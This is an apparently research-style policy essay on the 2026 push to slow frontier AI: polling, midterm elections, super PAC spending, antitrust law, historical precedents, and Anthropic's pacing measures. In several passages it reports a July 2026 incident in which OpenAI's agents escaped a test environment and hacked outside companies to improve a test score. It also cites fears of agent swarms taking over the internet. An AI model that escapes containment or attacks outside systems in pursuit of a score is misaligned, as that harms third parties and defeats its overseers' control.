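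A month earlier, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had signed a letter asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act's main obligations. The opposition thus extended well beyond companies that build AI models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months. The letter's influence on that proposal is unclear, but the episode suggests that Koonin's broad coalition can form when rules directly burden businesses that use AI. It is weaker evidence about a frontier slowdown, because most of those businesses could continue as before.

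### What voters say they want

Koonin wrote in June 2026 that Americans who resist AI object mainly to how people use it and how much energy it needs, not to the United States staying at the frontier. Polls from later in the year suggest that many people also object to the pace of development itself.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted in late September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Republicans, 54 percent thought it was developing too quickly, even though President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting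 innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

Other polls found a similar mood, though their questions differed:

- Half of the voters in a September poll said AI was moving too fast, according to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about models acting on their own to harm people.
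- More than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI in a study that Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, described in October.

These answers are a problem for Koonin's account, but people could give them without having to accept any downside of a slowdown. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of lost jobs or unwanted chatbots on their phone, and may not support any particular rule. A better question would include a trade-off, such as whether people would accept a year's delay to new models if it also delayed some new medicines. Support would probably fall, and it would be useful to know by how much.

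Politicians also have to act on public opinion before it can change policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that voters backed guardrails in the November midterm elections and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. But guardrails could mean safety tests or protection for children, neither of which would necessarily slow AI development.

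### Votes against data centres

On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. The opposition crosses party lines. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a backlash that has brought together a left-wing senator and a former Trump strategist.

However, local opponents of data centres usually complain about electricity bills, water and noise, so a vote against a data centre isn't a vote to slow frontier research. Someone who wants AI to cure cancer as soon as possible may still not want to live next to a data centre with 100,000 chips. Moving the chips to the next county also does little for people who fear superintelligence.

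Enough local votes could still affect the frontier by limiting compute. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors of short-term moratoria that could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity. Suppose a company's compute was due to quadruple in a year and local bans blocked 45 percent of the increase. The company would end the year with 2.65 times its starting compute instead of four times, about three and a half months behind schedule. The real delay to research could be much shorter, because many affected projects would only be late, and companies could build abroad or move chips from customers to research.

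Polling on the election itself often combines AI and data centres. In an NBC exit poll cited in Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), 56 percent of voters called the two a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the Democrats' victories to anxiety about AI and tech. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. The exit poll is consistent with both views, since a voter can care about AI and still have voted the same way without it.

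### What the campaign money bought

The midterms were also the first general election in which AI campaign groups spent heavily. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The main pro-industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

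The industry's critics outspent it, which Olson would not have expected. By Gage's count, pro-industry groups had spent $27.9 million by 6 November, while groups that favoured AI safety or opposed the industry on populist grounds had spent $44.4 million. (Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million for both sides.) The critics had a few very rich backers, so they didn't have to persuade millions of people to send $38. One of those backers was an AI company, so the result is less of a victory for the general public than it looks from the totals.

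*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the nonprofit didn't spend the money on elections. Amodei separately gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million backing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the industry became more cautious. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent the most on any of these races, putting $4.8 million behind a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.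 She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

A group's win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because the group can back candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The same is true of the industry's critics. All 11 candidates that two populist groups targeted lost, but Democrats were winning almost everywhere that night, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races also lost.

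The results therefore give little evidence that a candidate's position on AI wins or loses elections. They may matter more for what politicians believe. A super PAC gets much of its power from lawmakers' fear that it will spend against them, and Hashim expects lawmakers to fear the AI industry less after November.

### Who could stop a law in Washington?

On the morning after the election, Hashim expected the Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to pass the US Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need another 11 senators and 29 representatives. That will make Trump the hardest person to bypass from January 2027.

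Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill anyway, because he hates losing and the companies are softening their opposition. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Such a law would not itself be a slowdown, but the regulator could impose one by withholding approval.

The Democrats could also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, point out that very different kinds of Democrat won and that they agree little on what to do. For example, a member elected to stop data centres may have no view on whether AI should help train its successors.

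States can also regulate AI, and by Koonin's count, state legislators introduced some 370 AI-related measures in 2026. This is why the fight over national rules matters so much to the industry. If Congress passed a weak law that overrode state laws, it would block stricter rules where they are easiest to pass.

### Do the leading companies want protection?

Some critics think the companies asking for a slowdown mainly want to protect themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's fears are sincere. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would make everyone adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has said the AI giants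 want "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026).

Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on the kind of rule. Suppose one company is six months ahead. If every company stops for a year and then continues at its old pace, the leader will still be six months ahead. If the government instead sets a ceiling at the leader's current level, rivals can catch up in about six months. Expensive audits favor large companies in general, because they can afford them more easily than start-ups can.

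A leading company that only wanted protection would therefore ask for a freeze and oppose a ceiling. The companies' proposals don't fit that pattern well. The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested would work like a ceiling, and Anthropic has asked for a lower compute threshold that it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, refused to join the push for pacing, citing liability and competition (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*). His refusal might show that a slowdown would be bad for business, but it is hard to interpret because a company can also profit from a cartel by staying out of it and selling more while the members hold back.

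Companies may support a rule because they would profit from it, as Yandle's bootleggers did. That is a reason to read the details of a proposal, especially since Altman says OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July employees' petition, but not to reject every rule that a large company supports. If a pause cut the risk of extinction by several percentage points, it would be worth having even if it also made Anthropic richer.

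### Can companies regulate themselves?

Karpf makes a stronger case against leaving enforcement to the companies. Amodei wants each frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

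He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid a fifth of that would soon apply for jobs at the company they were checking, but matching that salary would probably mean relying on the industry for the money. He compares the situation to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

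Anthropic answers that it has already committed to giving the evaluators access, without waiting for its competitors or a law. That is better than nothing, but a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily. A government could deal with most of Karpf's objection by choosing and paying the evaluators itself.

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects to three things she says AI companies have asked for: immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that handles only AI, and a federal law that overrides state laws. The Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's examples of a regulator that served the industry it regulated, also handled a single industry. But a general consumer agency may not understand frontier models well enough to regulate them.

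### When does cooperation become collusion?

US antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down, because an agreement to hold back products is close to what a cartel does. Protecting public safety isn't a general defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

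Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Constantin points out that the plaintiffs are making the same argument Zuckerberg gave for staying out.

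The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar statements by several executives are not enough to prove one. US law also generally protects companies that jointly lobby for a law, even when their motives are selfish. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, when it sided with railroads that had campaigned for laws to hurt the trucking industry. Public calls for regulation are therefore much safer legally than a private deal about release dates.

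*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) considers whether existing law already allows competitors to cooperate on safety or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. Guidance seems more sensible than an exemption. Regulators could tell companies that they may share details of a dangerous failure, for example, without letting them agree on prices or release dates.

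A private cartel might not last anyway. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that tech executives could imitate the oil exporters' cartel, because they are too competitive. Each member of a cartel gains by secretly producing more, just as each AI company may gain by secretly continuing its research. A government that enforced a slowdown would overcome both the rivalry and the cheating. That is good for safety, but it is also what Stigler thought industries wanted from their regulators. The government could limit the benefit to incumbents by leaving new companies free to catch up and by banning price agreements.

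### How the politics changes as AI spreads

The longer AI development continues at full speed, the more people will have a reason to protect it. Companies sign leases, pension funds buy shares, and hospitals reorganise their work around models they would struggle to replace. Irwin and colleagues note that tech stocks fell in the week of the midterms, before any law had passed, on fears that the Democrats would slow data centre construction. If AI accounts for an even larger share of people's savings in 2028, politicians will find it harder to risk a fall in share prices.

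Visible harm makes restraint easier, but people don't always restrain the right thing. Higher electricity bills lead to votes against data centres, and lost jobs lead to demands that the government protect workers. Neither harm is much of a guide to how fast companies should build stronger models. A more relevant warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its training in response.

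Dependence on AI tends to grow steadily, whereas public attention after an accident usually fades within months. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have a better chance if they draft a bill and find most of the votes before an accident, as Senator Kefauver did with his drug bill before the thalidomide story broke.

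## What have attempts to slow a technology achieved?

Governments and scientists have held back technologies before, in some cases for decades. To judge what an attempt achieved, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A technology nobody wanted would not have spread even without a ban, and a ban that failed to stop a technology may still have delayed it.

### Britain's ban on exporting machines

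In the late 18th century Britain had the best textile machines in the world and tried to keep them to itself. Parliament had restricted the emigration of skilled workers since 1719, and in the 1770s and 1780s it also banned the export of textile machinery, tools and drawings. It lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and the ban on exporting machines in 1843.

Despite the ban, the knowledge spread abroad. Samuel Slater, who had trained with a business partner of the inventor Richard Arkwright, sailed for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had rebuilt Arkwright's spinning machinery in Rhode Island, largely from memory. Another emigrant, William Cockerill, was building machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his family's firm became one of the largest machine makers in Europe. British engineers complained that the ban was mostly helping their foreign competitors.

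Arkwright's first water-powered mill had opened in 1771, so America was about 19 years behind. The ban presumably explains part of that delay, but America also had few experienced mechanics, and nobody knows how much sooner the machines would have arrived if exports had been legal. The ban slowed progress in other countries but not in Britain, where manufacturers kept improving their machines throughout.

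### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

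The delay lasted between seven months and two years, depending on the experiment. The field caught up quickly. In 1978 researchers working with the company Genentech made human insulin in bacteria, and regulators approved it in 1982. Genentech used genes that chemists had built from scratch, because the guidelines were looser for these than for natural human DNA. A rival team from Harvard used natural human DNA, so it had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England for its experiment.

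Without the moratorium, some of this work would have started sooner. It probably would not have caused a disaster, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg's group had feared. But the delay did little harm, and it gave officials time to write rules before there was an industry to oppose them. It also helped that few laboratories could do the work and that most of them depended on public money.

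### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries later banned cloning people, although the United States never passed a federal law against it. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

Hardly anyone wanted human cloning, which helps explain why the laws against it look like a complete success. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so anyone who tried the same method on people would have expected many failed pregnancies. Most infertile couples also had better options. The laws may have prevented a few rogue attempts, but they didn't have to hold back an industry.

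Human genetic manipulation is a harder test of restraint, because parents might pay for healthier children. AI Impacts points out that countries have barely pursued it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. A Chinese scientist who edited babies' genes went to prison.

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

US regulators approved no construction of new nuclear power plants between 1978 and 2012, and power companies cancelled about half of all the reactors they had ever ordered. Stricter rules after Three Mile Island made plants slower and more expensive to build. But orders had collapsed before the accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive. France went ahead with building reactors and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with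 about a fifth in the United States. The French example suggests that America could have built far more reactors, though it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to regulation.

This happened because the plants became a bad investment in one country after another, not because of a treaty or worldwide surveillance. The rest of the economy kept growing in the meantime.

Efforts to control nuclear weapons did more to keep new countries from getting them than to limit the largest arsenals. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads. The countries with large arsenals made few cuts until the Cold War was ending. But fewer countries built weapons than President Kennedy feared. He warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. The 1968 treaty against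 the spread of nuclear weapons is part of the reason, along with American pressure and promises of protection. Some countries also decided that they didn't need a bomb.

Several countries turned away from nuclear power and their voters tolerated it, which counts against Koonin's claim that people won't give up a technology with many beneficiaries. But those countries had coal and gas as substitutes, and it is less clear whether people would accept existing AI models in place of stronger ones.

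### A vaccine that few companies pursued

Katja Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts lists valuable technologies that people seem to have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. Besides cloning and nuclear energy, the list includes geoengineering, fracking, genetically modified food and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes sore throats and can lead to rheumatic heart disease. US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

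The ban followed a small trial in which some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, a disease the vaccine was meant to prevent. Other countries could have run their own trials, but no vaccine reached the market anywhere. The ban can't be the only reason, since there was still no approved vaccine 20 years after it ended. The bacterium has many strains, and most of the people it kills live in poor countries, so companies had little reason to invest. But if the ban did delay a vaccine, it may have been a mistake, because a vaccine that prevented a tenth of the deaths and arrived ten years earlier would have saved half a million lives.

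Grace uses such cases to argue that a valuable technology isn't bound to arrive on schedule. Even without opposition, small obstacles can cause long delays. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Grace suspects that people who discuss AI treat any economic pressure as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless.

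She also thinks people imagine coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Stigma and shared beliefs can stop people from doing something without a treaty. If unaligned superintelligence would probably destroy its makers, they have no deep economic reason to build it, but the danger will deter them only if they believe in it.

Her list is good evidence that restraint is possible but weak evidence of how often it works, because she selected technologies that had slowed down. A fair estimate would also have to count the technologies that people tried and failed to slow.

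### Which cases resemble AI?

The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Technology | Economic value | Military value | How easily outsiders could detect it | What restraint achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines | High | Low | Machines easily, know-how hardly at all | Probably delayed foreign rivals by some years |
| Recombinant DNA | High, but mostly later | Moderate | Hard | Delayed some experiments by up to two years |
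| Human cloning | Low | Low | Hard until a birth | No confirmed births |
| Nuclear power | High | Moderate | Easy | Contributed to a long halt in US construction |
| Nuclear weapons | Low | Very high | Fairly easy | Slowed their spread, but not the superpowers |
| Strep A vaccine | Moderate | None | Easy | Contributed to decades of delay |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | Large data centres easily, methods hardly at all | |

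The earlier cases include no lasting restraint on a technology that combined very high economic value, high military value and methods that were easy to hide. AI has all three, so a worldwide ban lasting decades looks harder to achieve than any restraint in the table, but a delay of a year or two would be much less unusual.

AI methods resemble Slater's knowledge because researchers can take them to a new employer in their heads. Slater could also rebuild a spinning machine with local craftsmen, but an engineer can't rebuild a chip factory from memory. Limits on chips should therefore last longer than Britain's ban did, at least until better methods make chips less important.

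The recombinant DNA case is the closest to what AI employees have tried, because in both cases the people doing the work warned about its risks. But Berg and his colleagues could stop their own experiments, while AI employees can't stop their employers, who have investors and competitors to worry about.

### The 2023 letter that nobody followed

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

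No leading lab announced a pause in response to the letter, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, within four months. The labs' reaction suggests that the letter did little to slow development. It may have made politicians take the risks more seriously, but ChatGPT was already doing that.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, and he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception and cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can learn plenty from today's models.

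This is a good reason to prefer a later pause for alignment research. But the letter's signatories also wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols that independent auditors would check, and that work didn't depend on stronger models. Companies were still making promises about auditors in December 2026, so six months spent on such protocols in 2023 might not have been wasted.

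### Slowing a rival with export controls

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. This is the largest attempt so far to slow AI by regulation, but it was aimed only at China's AI. Like Britain's ban, it was meant to keep the country that imposed it ahead.

Nvidia soon designed a chip for China, the H800, that met the limits because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The US government banned it a year later, but Chinese companies had already bought many, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train the model behind R1. The controls have also loosened at times. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a much stronger chip than those the rules had allowed.

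Some evidence suggests that the controls worked. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. With more chips, Chinese companies could have run more experiments and served more customers, so the American lead would probably be shorter without the controls. Nobody knows how much shorter, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. The controls also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, much as Britain's ban gave business to Cockerill.

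Export controls do nothing to slow the global frontier while American companies are ahead. Nvidia can sell other customers many of the chips it would have sold to China, and some of those customers are building frontier models. The controls could help a slowdown only if the United States used the extra lead to slow down, and so far it has mostly used that lead to keep developing AI.

### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

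In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a domestic release of an AI model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had created a supposedly voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

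Customers would otherwise have had the two models for those 19 days. The effect on capability is much harder to detect. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's June model, Fable 5, scored 169.9, and Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August, so a stronger model was ready within about two months.

The withdrawal still set an important precedent, because in 2023 it was unclear whether a US government would make a leading AI company take a model off the market. But to slow development as well, a government would have to examine the company's internal work.

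### The petition, the essay and the Accord

The July petition by AI employees, by contrast, was about development itself. Its signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, so continued progress doesn't mean the petition failed. Amodei took up its language two months later, when he made "pacing the frontier" the goal of his plan.

Amodei's essay of 12 September went further than the petition. He wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though he expected progress to "still seem fast". He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of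 billions of dollars in damage.

The essay proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and it was the only step Anthropic promised to take alone. The second was for companies in democracies to agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Altman supported the idea of giving evaluators this access, while Zuckerberg stayed out of the push for pacing.

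President Trump rejected a slowdown, and his administration encouraged companies to police themselves instead. On 29 September he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only machines far smarter than people. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

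The White House added deadlines in December, when six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

None of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models. They might still help a later slowdown, because a regulator couldn't enforce one without people inside the companies who know what to look for. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. This is progress on the first step of Amodei's plan, though the evaluators soon reported a finding that was awkward for Anthropic.

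### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On benchmarks, the company appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October, and Amodei published his call to slow down during that time.

The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

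METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup. If so, a rule that kept AI out of AI research might have cut the pace from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.2 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI's effect on individual researchers must be far larger than its effect on overall progress.

Cotra notes that progress comes partly from larger training runs, which AI hasn't sped up, so doubling the overall rate would require better methods to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the output of labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally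 report a 12-fold gain. This is only a simple model, but it suggests that a company could slow down a lot by restricting its researchers' use of AI, even if it kept all its chips.

Anthropic had told investors in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is plausibly part of the reason. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR also thinks that those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold, and that the public version of the August risk report understated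 the acceleration.

Progress elsewhere was fast too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of models that are already public that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Releases slowed more than research

Anthropic didn't immediately comment on METR's report when the Associated Press asked. But in September it had written that it would expect its measurements of AI development to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. That statement is consistent with Amodei's promise, since he never said in September that Anthropic would slow down alone. METR's work also ended less than seven weeks after his essay, too soon to show much effect from a change in policy.

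Kaplan's data from December cover a few more weeks and include three models that Anthropic had not released. The table compares each with Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4 and was the strongest released Claude model when Kaplan published the data.

| Month in 2026 | Internal model's score | Compared with Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | 3.6 points lower |
| September | 181.8 | 2.4 points higher |
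| November | 186.3 | 6.9 points higher |

The internal score rose by 10.5 points in about three months. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's released models took about eight months to gain as much, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There is no sign in these scores that capability growth had slowed by November, though three models are a small sample and, as Lewis argues, a point on such a scale may not mean the same thing at every level. The internal model's lead over Anthropic's released models also grew, from 1.2 points over Fable 5.1 in August to 6.9 points over Fable 5.2 in November, as we would expect if a company held back releases while its research continued.

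OpenAI also had a stronger model in November than any it sold. 机器之心 reports that the model's loss on OpenAI's own code was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI had paused training after its agents escaped in July, but the pause evidently didn't prevent further progress by November.

A growing gap between the models a company has and those it releases can be good or bad for safety. Customers can't misuse a model they don't have, and evaluators get more time to test it. But delaying a release does little to reduce the danger from the company's own research. The public also learns later how far AI has come, which makes it harder for voters and legislators to respond.

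### What Anthropic offered in November

On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's first steps to slow its own research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes four measures.

| Measure | What it delays | Likely effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in research on its successors | A few days per model |
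| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The next model, from November to January | Up to the length of the delay |
| Later full internal deployment | Wider use of a frontier model by staff | Some, if it would have sped up their research |
| Pause in general release | Customers' access to new frontier models | Little, or a small gain if it frees chips for research |

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day waiting period absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI. Six waits would then add 84 days in total.

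Even 84 days overstates the delay, as he hints, because researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait. Suppose a new model would make research 20 percent faster. In 14 days with the old model, researchers would do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait would set them back only 2.3 days, and six waits about two weeks. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants governments to require would set them back two to three months over six generations.

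A longer wait would also usually leave researchers working at least one model behind. Anthropic's three unreleased models date from August, September and November, so with a 90-day wait a stronger model would usually have arrived before researchers could use the previous one. This resembles the AI Futures Project's rule about older research models, which did poorly in Gan's main scenario but much better when he assumed that safety research grows more productive with compute.

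The pretraining delay is probably the more important step. Without it, Anthropic would have started the run in November. But Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning during the delay, and it can use the chips meant for the run for experiments. Even if a company stopped all capability work for six weeks, it would still make 1.77 times as much progress in a year as it used to if it worked at twice its old pace for the other 46 weeks. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January, which could make the effect larger.

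Amodei has asked what to do with extra time, and Anthropic's delay offers at least one answer. It let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The fixes make it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to escape, but they don't show whether the next model will share people's goals.

We also don't know whether Anthropic moved compute from capability research to safety. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, according to Bot Mutiny. In Gan's model, how a lab uses its compute during a pause matters more than the pause itself, so this is a serious gap in the evidence.

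### Why the company won't go further alone

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and he thinks people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also defends what he calls a race to the top, in which a leading company adopts careful practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that staying ahead also accelerates the field.

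Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to superintelligence encourages others to race too, and that Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop alone and warn the public. He argues that anyone who might be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

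The evidence so far supports Amodei's claim that rivals copy some practices, since OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators. But embedding evaluators doesn't delay a company's next model. Rivals would give up far more by copying a 90-day wait, and Anthropic itself has adopted only a 14-day version.

Amodei now wants Congress to take the larger steps. His outline for a law has five elements. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) would make companies examine their models and let outsiders see the results. Only the last two, a speed limit on self-improvement and broader pacing of the frontier, directly address how fast capability grows. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they follow the federal rules.

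If Congress passed only the first three of the five elements, the United States would have something like a mandatory version of the Accord. Companies would know more about their models and might delay some releases, but they could keep developing stronger models as fast as before.
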